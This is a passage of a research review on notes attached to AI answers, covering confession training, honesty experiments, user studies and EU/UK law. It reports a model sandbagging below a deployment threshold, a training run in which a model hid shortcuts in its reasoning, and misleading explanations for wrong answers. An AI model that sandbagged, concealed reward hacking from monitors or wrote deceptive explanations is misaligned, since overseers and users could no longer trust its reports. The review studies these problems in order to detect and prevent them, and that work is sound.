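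The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. In its confession about the chef's letter, it reported that it had labelled the sentences with the required counts without actually meeting them. Barak and colleagues think the judge could recognise this failure once the confession pointed it out, even though it couldn't reliably find such failures alone.

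The experiment is good evidence that a report can stay accurate while the answers get worse. It doesn't show how much of that accuracy came from confession training, because the researchers did not run the same experiment without that training.

### Following instructions is not a cause

A confession report covers whether an answer followed its instructions, and the laptop recommendation followed them perfectly. A student who could see the list of objectives would still learn that the shop wanted to sell overstocked models, but not whether this had changed the recommendation.

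One of OpenAI's results shows the difference. After the first post, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the training generally made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure and less likely to write that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model gave wrong answers after reading that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%.

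On this test, the confessions seemed to get worse with training. When the researchers read them, they found the model had usually admitted submitting wrong answers but had not explained that it was trying to stay below the limit. They regard most of these confessions as borderline. Such a confession is nearly complete as a compliance report, but as a causal annotation it omits the most important thing, the model's reason for submitting wrong answers.

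Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor, a model that tries to detect particular features of another model's behaviour. In several tests, the monitor had to judge whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, it did worse with a confession than with the model's chain of thought. The researchers did not find this surprising, because confessions are about wrongdoing. In some cases, adding the confession helped.

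The fixed format is also a limitation, because a model may truthfully answer every question in the report and still leave out something its developers never thought to ask about. A chain of thought has no set questions, so it is more likely to reveal an unexpected problem. However, OpenAI found that confessions remained effective when the model had answered without writing any reasoning, which leaves no chain of thought to read.

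The third part of the report is closest to a precautionary annotation, and a developer could adapt it easily. A causal annotation would need a different question, such as "Which instructions changed this answer?", and a way to score the reply. The experiments by Cheah and colleagues could provide the scores. The developer would rerun some answers with each instruction removed in turn, reward the replies that matched the results, and keep that reward separate from the one for the answers.

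### Honesty or thoroughness?

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic has tested similar methods, doubts that OpenAI's training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking was already good at confessing before the training, and improved only slightly. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers, but it isn't clear that they gave it any reason to lie about this afterwards. If it wasn't lying in its reports before the training, the training can't have made it lie less.

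OpenAI's researchers supplied evidence for this view when they looked for deliberate omissions in the untrained model's mistaken confessions and found none. Marks concluded that the trained model had probably become more thorough, or better at writing this kind of report.

Marks had first suspected that the model was learning what the judge model scored highly. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that training and testing used different judges. The training judge assessed a report's general accuracy, while the test judge checked for one specific kind of misbehaviour. Marks then dropped that explanation, but Wu pointed out a related risk. The training judge seemed to give longer confessions higher scores, and a longer confession contains more sentences that a test judge might count as an admission. False confessions had become slightly more common on some tests.

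Anthropic's experiments give a second reason for doubt. OpenAI hopes that a model will learn to treat the confession as a separate place where only honesty counts. Marks's group tried to create a similar "honest-only" block of text beside the ordinary answer. They trained models to write the block in an unusual style, and in one version they also trained the models to lie in their ordinary answers to the same questions they had to answer truthfully in the block. None of these variations worked better than training the model to be honest in its ordinary answers and then asking it to fill in the block.

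The ordinary honesty training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test that were built to make the model lie and were not part of the training. That is a substantial improvement, but the model was still dishonest almost half the time. In three of the tests, the researchers had first trained the model to lie. A model trained to hide one fact became less likely to hide it after learning to be honest about unrelated matters.

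Marks thinks such training works only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied. Another group trained a model to lie in half of its first replies and always tell the truth when asked about them, which made it more honest elsewhere. When they left out the lying and trained only the truthful follow-ups, the effect almost disappeared, because the model already gave truthful follow-ups.

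Boaz Barak of OpenAI agreed that the untrained model confessed well and that the tests were not designed to provoke false confessions, but he remained cautiously optimistic about a separate honest report. OpenAI's method doesn't need questions designed to catch lies, so the company can use it throughout ordinary training and on a much larger scale. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues were still planning the larger tests that would show whether the results hold.

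The two sides also disagree about what would have happened in the word-count experiment without confession training. Wu expected the confessions to be much less accurate, and Barak expected their accuracy to stay level. Marks thought it might even rise, because in some unpublished experiments a model that learned to cheat at coding had also become better at recognising cheating. Repeating the word-count experiment without confession training would settle this.

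Wu argued that trying harder to find the truth is close to honesty for most purposes. This is reasonable for many annotations, since a student who learns that the chatbot hasn't checked today's price benefits equally whether training made it more honest or more careful. The difference matters when someone wants the chatbot to conceal something. If the shop's system prompt also said "Do not mention our stock levels", a chatbot that had only become more careful might follow that instruction more closely. A more demanding test of confession training would include such instructions and check whether the report still disclosed them.

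### Penalising what a model admits

Training can also make reports less truthful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The run was small and did not produce any of Google's released models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

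During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while the features of its solutions that usually indicate cheating became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating less. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. For every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 went unmentioned. By the end there would have been 1,260, with about 459 unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

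The result comes from one small run and concerns written reasoning, not notes addressed to a reader. But a developer could easily put the same pressure on explanatory notes. Suppose the laptop shop trained its chatbot on customers' ratings, and customers gave lower ratings whenever a note mentioned surplus stock. The chatbot could improve its ratings by ignoring the stock instruction, but that would disobey the shop. It could also improve them while still obeying the shop, by following the instruction and leaving it out of the note.

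OpenAI's separate reward removes this pressure as long as developers keep it separate. They may be tempted to penalise answers whenever the model confesses to a fault, because a confession identifies behaviour they want to train away. If they did, the model would earn more reward by confessing less. Google tries to avoid a similar mistake with the monitors that read its models' reasoning. According to a passage of its report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, it avoids training directly against these monitors or using their output as a training signal. A developer could apply the same rule to explanatory notes.

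## Do annotations help the people who read them?

Notes under an answer help readers if they lead to better decisions. Researchers call this goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring how much people trust the answers, or how often they accept them, can't show whether notes achieve this goal.

### Trust and correct decisions

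Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two groups of people decide which answers to accept, and only one group sees the annotations.

| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75 | 78 |
| Right answers rejected | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 | 2 |
| **All answers accepted** | **90** | **96** |
| **Correct decisions** | **80** | **80** |

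The group with notes accepts more answers, and a survey would probably find that its members trust the AI more. But both groups decide correctly 80 times, because the notes lead people to accept three more right answers and three more wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would also decide correctly 80 times.

The notes do harm when accepting a wrong answer costs more than rejecting a right one. If each wrong answer accepted costs €200 and each right answer rejected costs €100, mistakes cost €3,500 in total without notes and €3,800 with them.

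The AI's accuracy also affects the result. In the example, notes raise acceptance from about 94% to 97.5% for right answers and from 75% to 90% for wrong ones. At these rates, if the AI were right 95% of the time, notes would raise the number of correct decisions from 90 to 93 in 100. If it were right half the time, notes would lower the number from 59 to 54. A company with a very accurate chatbot could therefore report that its notes improve decisions even if they only make people more likely to accept whatever it says. To rule this out, a study has to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

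### The evaluation planned in the proposal

Petrocchi and colleagues plan to collect trust ratings, which could show that people find the notes confusing or off-putting, but not whether the notes deserve trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one kind of explanation rated answers equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful.

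Palod and colleagues also asked people whether various explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the explanations that a different model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning texts that the answering model wrote before answering. A developer who relied on these ratings would choose the explanations with the weaker connection to the answer.

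The planned comparison of decisions with and without notes could show a real benefit, but Petrocchi and colleagues don't define decision quality or state how many of the answers would be wrong. The notes group would also see several types of note together, so the benefit of a useful caution could hide the harm done by a persuasive justification. The group without notes might still see explanations, because chatbots rarely give an answer without supporting details, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.

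The last part of the plan, which relates the length of explanations to users' self-reported expertise, would reveal little about whether explanations help. A developer could produce a perfect correlation by programming the system to show longer explanations to self-described experts, even if the extra length didn't improve their decisions.

### Reasons

Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot answered each question, correctly half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of reasons, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

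| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People with no notes did worse than guessing because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Reasons increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about five. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, the share who would have asked one fell from 65% without reasons to 28% with them.

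Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. The contradictions were accidental and occurred on only three questions, which may be unusual. Still, the result suggests that an explanation can help when something in it lets the reader catch the mistake.

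Palod and colleagues used harder material. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct judgements |
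|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the model's written reasoning made just as many correct judgements as people who saw the two-sided arguments, and accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw nothing. Each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers in total. If two-sided arguments made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 54.2% and 46.9% would still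 appear by chance about 30% of the time.

Two-sided arguments did worse in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025). People gave 3,000 ratings, on a scale from one to five, of how plausible answers to everyday questions were. They rated each answer after reading arguments by GPT-4o for it, against it or both. The comparison ratings, without arguments, came from an earlier study. The table shows the average ratings for questions about social situations.

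| Arguments shown | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| For | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| For and against | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers slightly less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it. Even weak arguments against an answer could make it seem less plausible. One objected to "bedroom" as a place to listen to the radio in private because households often share bedrooms. On a second set of questions, about general common sense, the gap between right and wrong answers fell from 1.9 points to 1.1 with arguments in favour and to 1.5 with arguments on both sides.

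The two studies' results may differ because of what their participants already knew. Most people know where to find privacy, so an argument can only distract them, but few of Palod and colleagues' participants could solve the exam problems. Those who said they immediately knew a solution judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with two-sided arguments, although these groups were very small. A two-sided note about laptops might therefore help a student who knows nothing about them and confuse one who already knows about them.

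### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of deliberately false explanations. In the study, 1,192 Americans each rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

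False explanations changed people's beliefs more than either false verdicts without explanations or honest explanations did. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people from this effect. False explanations were less convincing when their reasons didn't support the verdict.

The comparison with honest explanations may have a flaw. One of the trivia examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If other items had the same problem, some of the effect attributed to deceptive explanations came from correct ones. That example can't explain the results with headlines, however.

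In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. They found that such explanations mislead both people and language models acting as judges. A developer therefore can't assume that a model would catch misleading explanations before customers see them.

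### Sources

Sources had the best results in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When shown without reasons, sources raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. Forty-five participants commented that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source.

Other participants took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. That did little harm here because the links led to real, relevant and generally accurate pages. It could do more harm if a shop's chatbot cited only the manufacturer's promotional pages.

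Adding reasons to the sources undid most of the protection. Agreement with wrong answers rose from 68.2% with sources alone to 76.9% with sources and reasons, almost the level with no notes at all. Explanatory metadata could have the same problem because it would put several notes under the same answer. A fluent note justifying the answer could make readers less likely to notice that a source contradicts the answer.

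### Confidence and warnings

Accurate confidence scores don't always improve people's decisions. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. Even an accurate score doesn't show which answers are wrong. To find those, readers need some knowledge of their own or a way to check.

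The effect also depends on where uncertainty is marked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on tokens, on the relations stated in an answer and on the whole answer. Marks on tokens increased agreement with the AI without making people better at finding errors. Marks on relations did not increase agreement, but people who saw them clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

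A moderate confidence score may even make an answer more credible. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites research by Xu and colleagues in which medium uncertainty increased trust. The proposal's sample note about 62% confidence could have the same effect. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should study how much people rely on what a model tells them, as well as how well calibrated the model is. It found that the context of a conversation significantly affects this reliance.

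The most direct test of warnings is *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. They answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw it with a general disclaimer, with its uncertain words highlighted, or rewritten to guide them without stating the answer.

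The changes reduced reliance on bad advice, but they generally also reduced reliance on good advice. In the example of 100 answers, a warning might make people reject five more wrong answers and five more right ones. They would then accept 80 answers instead of 90 and still make 80 correct decisions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. Leaving out the answer helped people rely on themselves when they should, but they took much longer.

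The disclaimer was the only change that improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. A general warning can't identify the wrong answers, but it may prompt people to check. People can check a logic question by rereading it, but they can't count beans hidden behind other beans. There were only two logic questions, so the result is promising but tentative.

### Does it help to disclose an influence?

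The ethical case for explanatory metadata assumes that people can respond better to an influence once they know about it. Labeling a text as AI-made is apparently not enough. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Attributing a message to an AI, attributing it to a human expert or leaving it unlabeled made no significant difference to this effect, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it.

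*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a much more informative disclosure. 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a policy using facts and evidence and to hide its aim. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent AI label and banner. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose.

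| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label gave people no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's effect fell by about half when people learned its instructions, which were new to them. This is the best evidence so far for the idea behind causal annotations, because the disclosure revealed what the operator had told the system to do.

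The study differs from the proposal in two ways that could matter. People saw the instructions before the conversation, while the proposal's notes would arrive with a finished answer. They also saw the instructions quoted directly, while the proposal's homework tutor only paraphrases its rule, and a friendly paraphrase might have much less effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect might fade as people get used to such disclosures, and that an operator could disclose something misleading.

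The experiment also can't show whether people made better decisions, because the policy questions had no agreed right answers. Some participants may have dismissed good arguments once they knew about the instructions. In the laptop case, doubting the recommendation helps the student if the stock instruction changed it, but could lead them to a worse laptop if the chatbot would have chosen the Model B anyway.

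There is less evidence on commercial influence, and it is less encouraging. The warnings and "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues tested did not significantly reduce the share of people who picked a promoted book. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite Boerman and colleagues' 2017 study of sponsored Facebook posts for the view that disclosure works when it reveals an intention people didn't already know about. A student already knows that a shop wants to sell laptops, but probably not that its chatbot is told to put overstocked models first. A note disclosing that instruction might therefore work better than a "Sponsored" label, but these experiments did not test such a note.

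Operators may be reluctant to try. People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

### Notes as arguments

Notes could still be useful even if they don't describe how the model works. *From Plausible to Actionable* recommends treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to examine. The explanations would be valuable for bringing out assumptions, uncertainties and alternatives. A medical system, for example, could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

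This is a good defence of justificatory notes, which readers can check without knowing how the model works. But the experiments suggest that it depends on readers having something to check. Reasons in general increased agreement with wrong answers, while sources and visibly self-contradictory reasons reduced it.

The same paper states that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is compatible with treating explanations as arguments, which can be good whatever caused the decision, because what must be true depends on what the reader wants to do. A student who wants a light laptop needs a true statement about the laptop, while someone who wants a different decision from the system needs one about the system.

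*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes a rejected loan applicant who is told that an income above $3,000 would have led to approval. If income had played no part in the decision, the applicant might take on extra work without improving their chances of getting the loan.

A true explanation can also be useless. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank telling an applicant that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The bank leaves out that she would also have been approved if she were a man. She can't realistically follow the advice, and she never learns that she has grounds for a complaint.

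### A better test

*Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) defines an explanation as misleading if it is both inaccurate and persuasive. It recommends measuring an explanation's accuracy and its effect on people's choices. An experiment on explanatory metadata could measure both by varying the answers and their annotations separately.

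Participants might choose laptops for customers whose needs and budgets the researchers have specified, so that each task has a best choice. They would choose alone first, then see a chatbot's recommendation and choose again. Half of the recommendations would be wrong. Some would have no notes, some true notes and some notes with a deliberate falsehood, such as these:

| Type of note | True version | False version |
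|---|---|---|
| Informative | The chatbot ignored the customer's need to edit films. | The chatbot took film editing into account. |
| Justificatory | The laptop weighs 2.1 kg. | The laptop weighs 1.2 kg. |
| Causal | The shop's stock instruction changed the recommendation. | The chatbot chose this laptop for its battery life. |
| Precautionary | The chatbot has not checked today's price. | The chatbot checked the price this morning. |

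Separate groups would each see one type of note, and another group would see all four. The researchers would record how often participants accepted right and wrong recommendations, how long they took and whether they opened the specification sheet. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell participants which notes were false, just as Danry and colleagues disclosed their deception.

The results would show how accurate notes have to be. If true notes led to six more correct decisions per 100 and false notes led to 12 fewer, the notes would help overall only if more than two-thirds of them were true.

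The experiment would need to be larger than Palod and colleagues' study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong recommendations from 75% to 65%, researchers would need about 330 independent judgements in each group, and more if each person made several. They should also repeat it over several weeks with only one recommendation in 20 wrong, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop reading the notes. A test in which half of the answers are wrong would not show this.

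## Who sees the annotations, where are they kept and who controls them?

A true note about surplus stock helps the student only if it is on the screen when they choose a laptop. Somebody also has to keep the note, and the evidence behind it, for it to help an inspector a year later. The shop could put its notes in four places.

### Four places for a note

| Place | What survives copying | What software can check | What it costs the reader |
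|---|---|---|---|
| In the text of the answer | The words, unless someone cuts them | Very little, because it first has to work out which sentences are notes | A longer answer every time |
| In separate fields that the app displays beside the answer | Usually nothing, because people copy only the answer | Whether each type is present and whether its figures match the logs | Little, if the app displays the notes well |
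| In a record behind a link | The link, which works for as long as the shop keeps the record | The same as with fields, plus changes between saved versions | A click |
| In a log that only auditors can open | Nothing | The most, since the log can hold the system prompt and the test runs | Nothing, but the reader gets no help from it |

People pass advice on, so it matters whether the notes are copied with it. If the student pastes the recommendation into a message to the parents who are paying, the parents will probably get the notes only if they are in the text rather than in separate fields. But notes can contain private information. The mortgage record includes the customer's budget limit of €1,100 a month, which an estate agent would see if the customer forwarded the whole answer.

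Separate fields, one for each type of annotation, are the best place for the master copy. A simple program can then find every answer with an empty causal field that the chatbot gave under the stock instruction, and can check a figure such as "nine of ten runs" against the log. Software can easily turn fields into prose, but turning prose back into fields requires interpretation, which introduces errors.

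Petrocchi and colleagues' algorithm loses this advantage. It writes a separate text for each type, but stores the texts without their labels and then merges them into a single explanation. For the laptop, the result might be: "The chatbot recommended the Model B because it weighs 1.2 kg, runs for 14 hours and is in stock." Each fact is true, but "because" presents the supporting reasons as causes, and the shop's instruction appears only as the harmless fact that the laptop is available. An auditor also couldn't search for missing causal notes, because there would be no empty field to find. Developers could avoid these problems by storing each label with its text and leaving out the merge.

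### A short note first

Few people want to read four notes under every answer, so one solution is to show a short note first and put the details behind a click. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* advises organisations to prioritise explanations according to the sector, the effect on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. If someone has to act quickly, for example, the consequences and the system's reliability should come first. For product recommendations, the ICO doubts that people want much detail about safety and performance, but it still recommends explaining the basic rationale and who is responsible.

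The laptop chatbot's short note could be "The shop asks this chatbot to put overstocked models first, and that changed its recommendation", followed by a contact address. The second layer could contain the test runs, the specifications and the unchecked price. For the mortgage, the first layer would also have to include the €4,000 early repayment charge, because a customer who plans to move needs to know about it before choosing.

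Layering also lets an operator hide a note while appearing to disclose it. In the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta, people opened a link to a source in only about a quarter of cases, so most readers would probably miss a causal note placed behind a link. A better rule is to put any note that could change the reader's decision in the first layer, even if the operator would prefer to put it elsewhere.

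The second layer is still useful to people who help the reader. The ICO points out that some people would rather leave complicated reasoning to an expert, such as a doctor. A student could likewise send the details to a friend who knows about computers.

### Four kinds of reader

An AI system's answer can affect someone other than the person who reads it. A bank employee might ask an AI system whether to approve a loan, read the annotations on its answer and turn the applicant down. The applicant receives a letter but never sees the annotations.

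| Reader | What they need | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| User, such as the student | Anything that could change their decision, in a sentence or two | In fields beside the answer |
| Operator, such as the shop | The instruction, document or model version behind a mistake | In the fields and the log |
| Auditor | The system prompt, the question, the answer, the notes as displayed and the test runs, for many customers | In the log |
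| Person affected, such as the loan applicant | The main reasons for the decision, the data behind it and a way to challenge it | In the letter, with a link to more detail |

An operator's staff may also have to act on a system's output. The ICO recommends giving them enough detail to reason from the evidence with the model's limitations in mind. It recommends giving people affected by a decision explanations that the most vulnerable among them can understand.

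Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* describes Margot Kaminski's similar reading of EU data protection law, in which individuals receive meaningful information while regulators and outside experts get deeper access. This division is sensible because the student couldn't use thousands of saliency scores and an auditor couldn't establish much from a two-sentence note. But the division protects the student only if an auditor compares the note with the evidence, and Nannini cites warnings that regulators may lack the expertise to examine complex systems.

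The log in the 2025 proposal wouldn't allow that comparison. As outlined, the algorithm saves the metadata but not the question, the answer or the finished explanation. An auditor might find that the shop's stock rule was active and still be unable to tell whether the chatbot had disclosed it to the student. Saving the complete exchange would solve this but would also put more personal information in the log.

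### Who can switch a note off?

The proposed algorithm lists all four types but runs a module only if the settings allow it. Petrocchi and colleagues write that "the user" enters the settings, but don't say whether this means the person asking the question or the business running the system. In most products, the operator would decide. The shop could switch off the causal module and leave the justificatory one on, and the student would then see three true notes with nothing to show that a fourth was missing.

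Readers should be able to hide notes they don't want. Operators shouldn't be able to stop the software from creating notes about their own instructions, because they have a conflict of interest. The company that runs the model could enforce this, since it receives the system prompt with every request. It could run the causal module itself and require operators to display the result. However, operators are its paying customers, and some would move to a less demanding supplier unless the law required every supplier to do the same.

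A weaker rule would let the shop withhold the note as long as the field read "withheld by the shop". The student wouldn't learn about the surplus stock but would at least know to ask.

Operators have legitimate reasons to keep a system prompt confidential. It may contain months of work that a competitor could copy, terms agreed with a supplier, or security rules that people could evade more easily if they had read them. But a note can disclose an instruction's effect without its wording. For example, "The shop's instructions about stock changed this recommendation" keeps the rest of the prompt private, though it still reveals that the shop has stock it wants to clear, which the shop might also prefer to keep quiet.

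A similar conflict reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and explained that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but claimed that the rest was a trade secret. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that she couldn't understand her score from this. The city authorities refused to enforce the ruling, although Dun & Bradstreet had given her no further information. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling.

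The court decided that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company does not have to disclose the algorithm itself, and a dispute about trade secrets can go to closed proceedings. The same compromise would suit system prompts. The shop would tell the student which rule affected the answer and show the full prompt only to a court or regulator, which could check that the note hadn't left anything out.

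### Profiles and logs

A log of explanations can reveal more about people than a log of their conversations. The proposal's algorithm adds the user profile to the metadata and saves all of it, so every record would contain a copy of what the shop knows about the customer. The evidence for causal notes can also be sensitive. For example, a travel site that tested whether apparent wealth affected its advice would have to record its guesses about which customers were rich.

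The shop could leave the profile out, because a layered presentation lets readers choose for themselves how much detail they want.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. Customers could therefore request at least part of a log intended for auditors. The GDPR also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, which can conflict with auditing. If the shop deletes its log after three months, a student who hears about the stock instruction a year later has no evidence that it affected their purchase. As a compromise, the shop could remove any personal data from the system prompts and test runs and keep them for years, but delete the conversations sooner unless someone has complained.

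Checking one person's explanation can also require data about other people. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert listed the minimum that the woman needed:

- her personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the formula she received was the one the company used. This is a much stronger test than judging whether an explanation sounds right, but it requires access to other people's credit scores. An auditor could do the comparison and tell her only the result.

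### What a signature proves

Companies can sign digital records so that others can detect changes. C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, uses such signatures to record where photographs, videos and other files came from and how people edited them. A shop could sign a laptop recommendation and its notes in a similar way:

1. Software turns the text into a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed a single letter of the text.
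2. The software signs the hash with a private key that only the shop should have.
3. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the shop.

If someone later changes 1.2 kg to 1.1 kg, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A successful check shows that someone with the shop's key signed the note and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the note is true. The signature would be valid on "The chatbot chose this laptop for its battery life" even if that were false, and on a record with no causal note at all.

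A signature also doesn't stop the shop from rewriting its own log, because the shop has the key and can sign the new version. The software could therefore give the student a hash of the log entry along with the answer. If the shop later changed the entry, for instance after a complaint, an auditor would find that the hashes no longer matched. To keep the log confidential, the software would have to add random characters to the entry before hashing it, so that nobody could work out its contents by trying likely texts. A signed false note would also be useful evidence, since the shop couldn't easily deny having issued it.

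### What the law requires in December 2026

Neither EU nor UK law specifically requires explanatory metadata, but some rules require similar information, mostly when an automated system makes an important decision about a person.

| Rule | Position on 5 December 2026 | Closest types of annotation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50: disclosing and marking AI content | Applies, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December | None |
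| EU AI Act, Article 86: explaining certain decisions | Probably has little effect before December 2027 | Causal and justificatory |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22: automated decisions | Applies | Causal and precautionary |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D: automated decisions | Applies since 5 February 2026 | Causal, justificatory and precautionary |

**Marking AI content.** The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out duties that began on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin, except for source code and very short strings. Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must visibly label it, unless a qualified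 person has reviewed its substance or an editor has control over it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. These marks can't replace any of the four annotations. Notes written by a language model are themselves AI-generated text, so they would presumably need the marks too.

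**The AI Act's right to an explanation.** According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for an explanation when a business or public body makes a decision about them using the output of a high-risk AI system from a list that covers areas such as employment, education and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

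Explaining the system's role calls for a causal annotation. The phrase "main elements" is vaguer, and a bank might satisfy it by listing good reasons for refusing a loan, whether or not those reasons determined the refusal.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The July regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It left Article 86 unchanged, so that article keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. One reading is that the right already applies because the list exists. Another is that it can't be used yet because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

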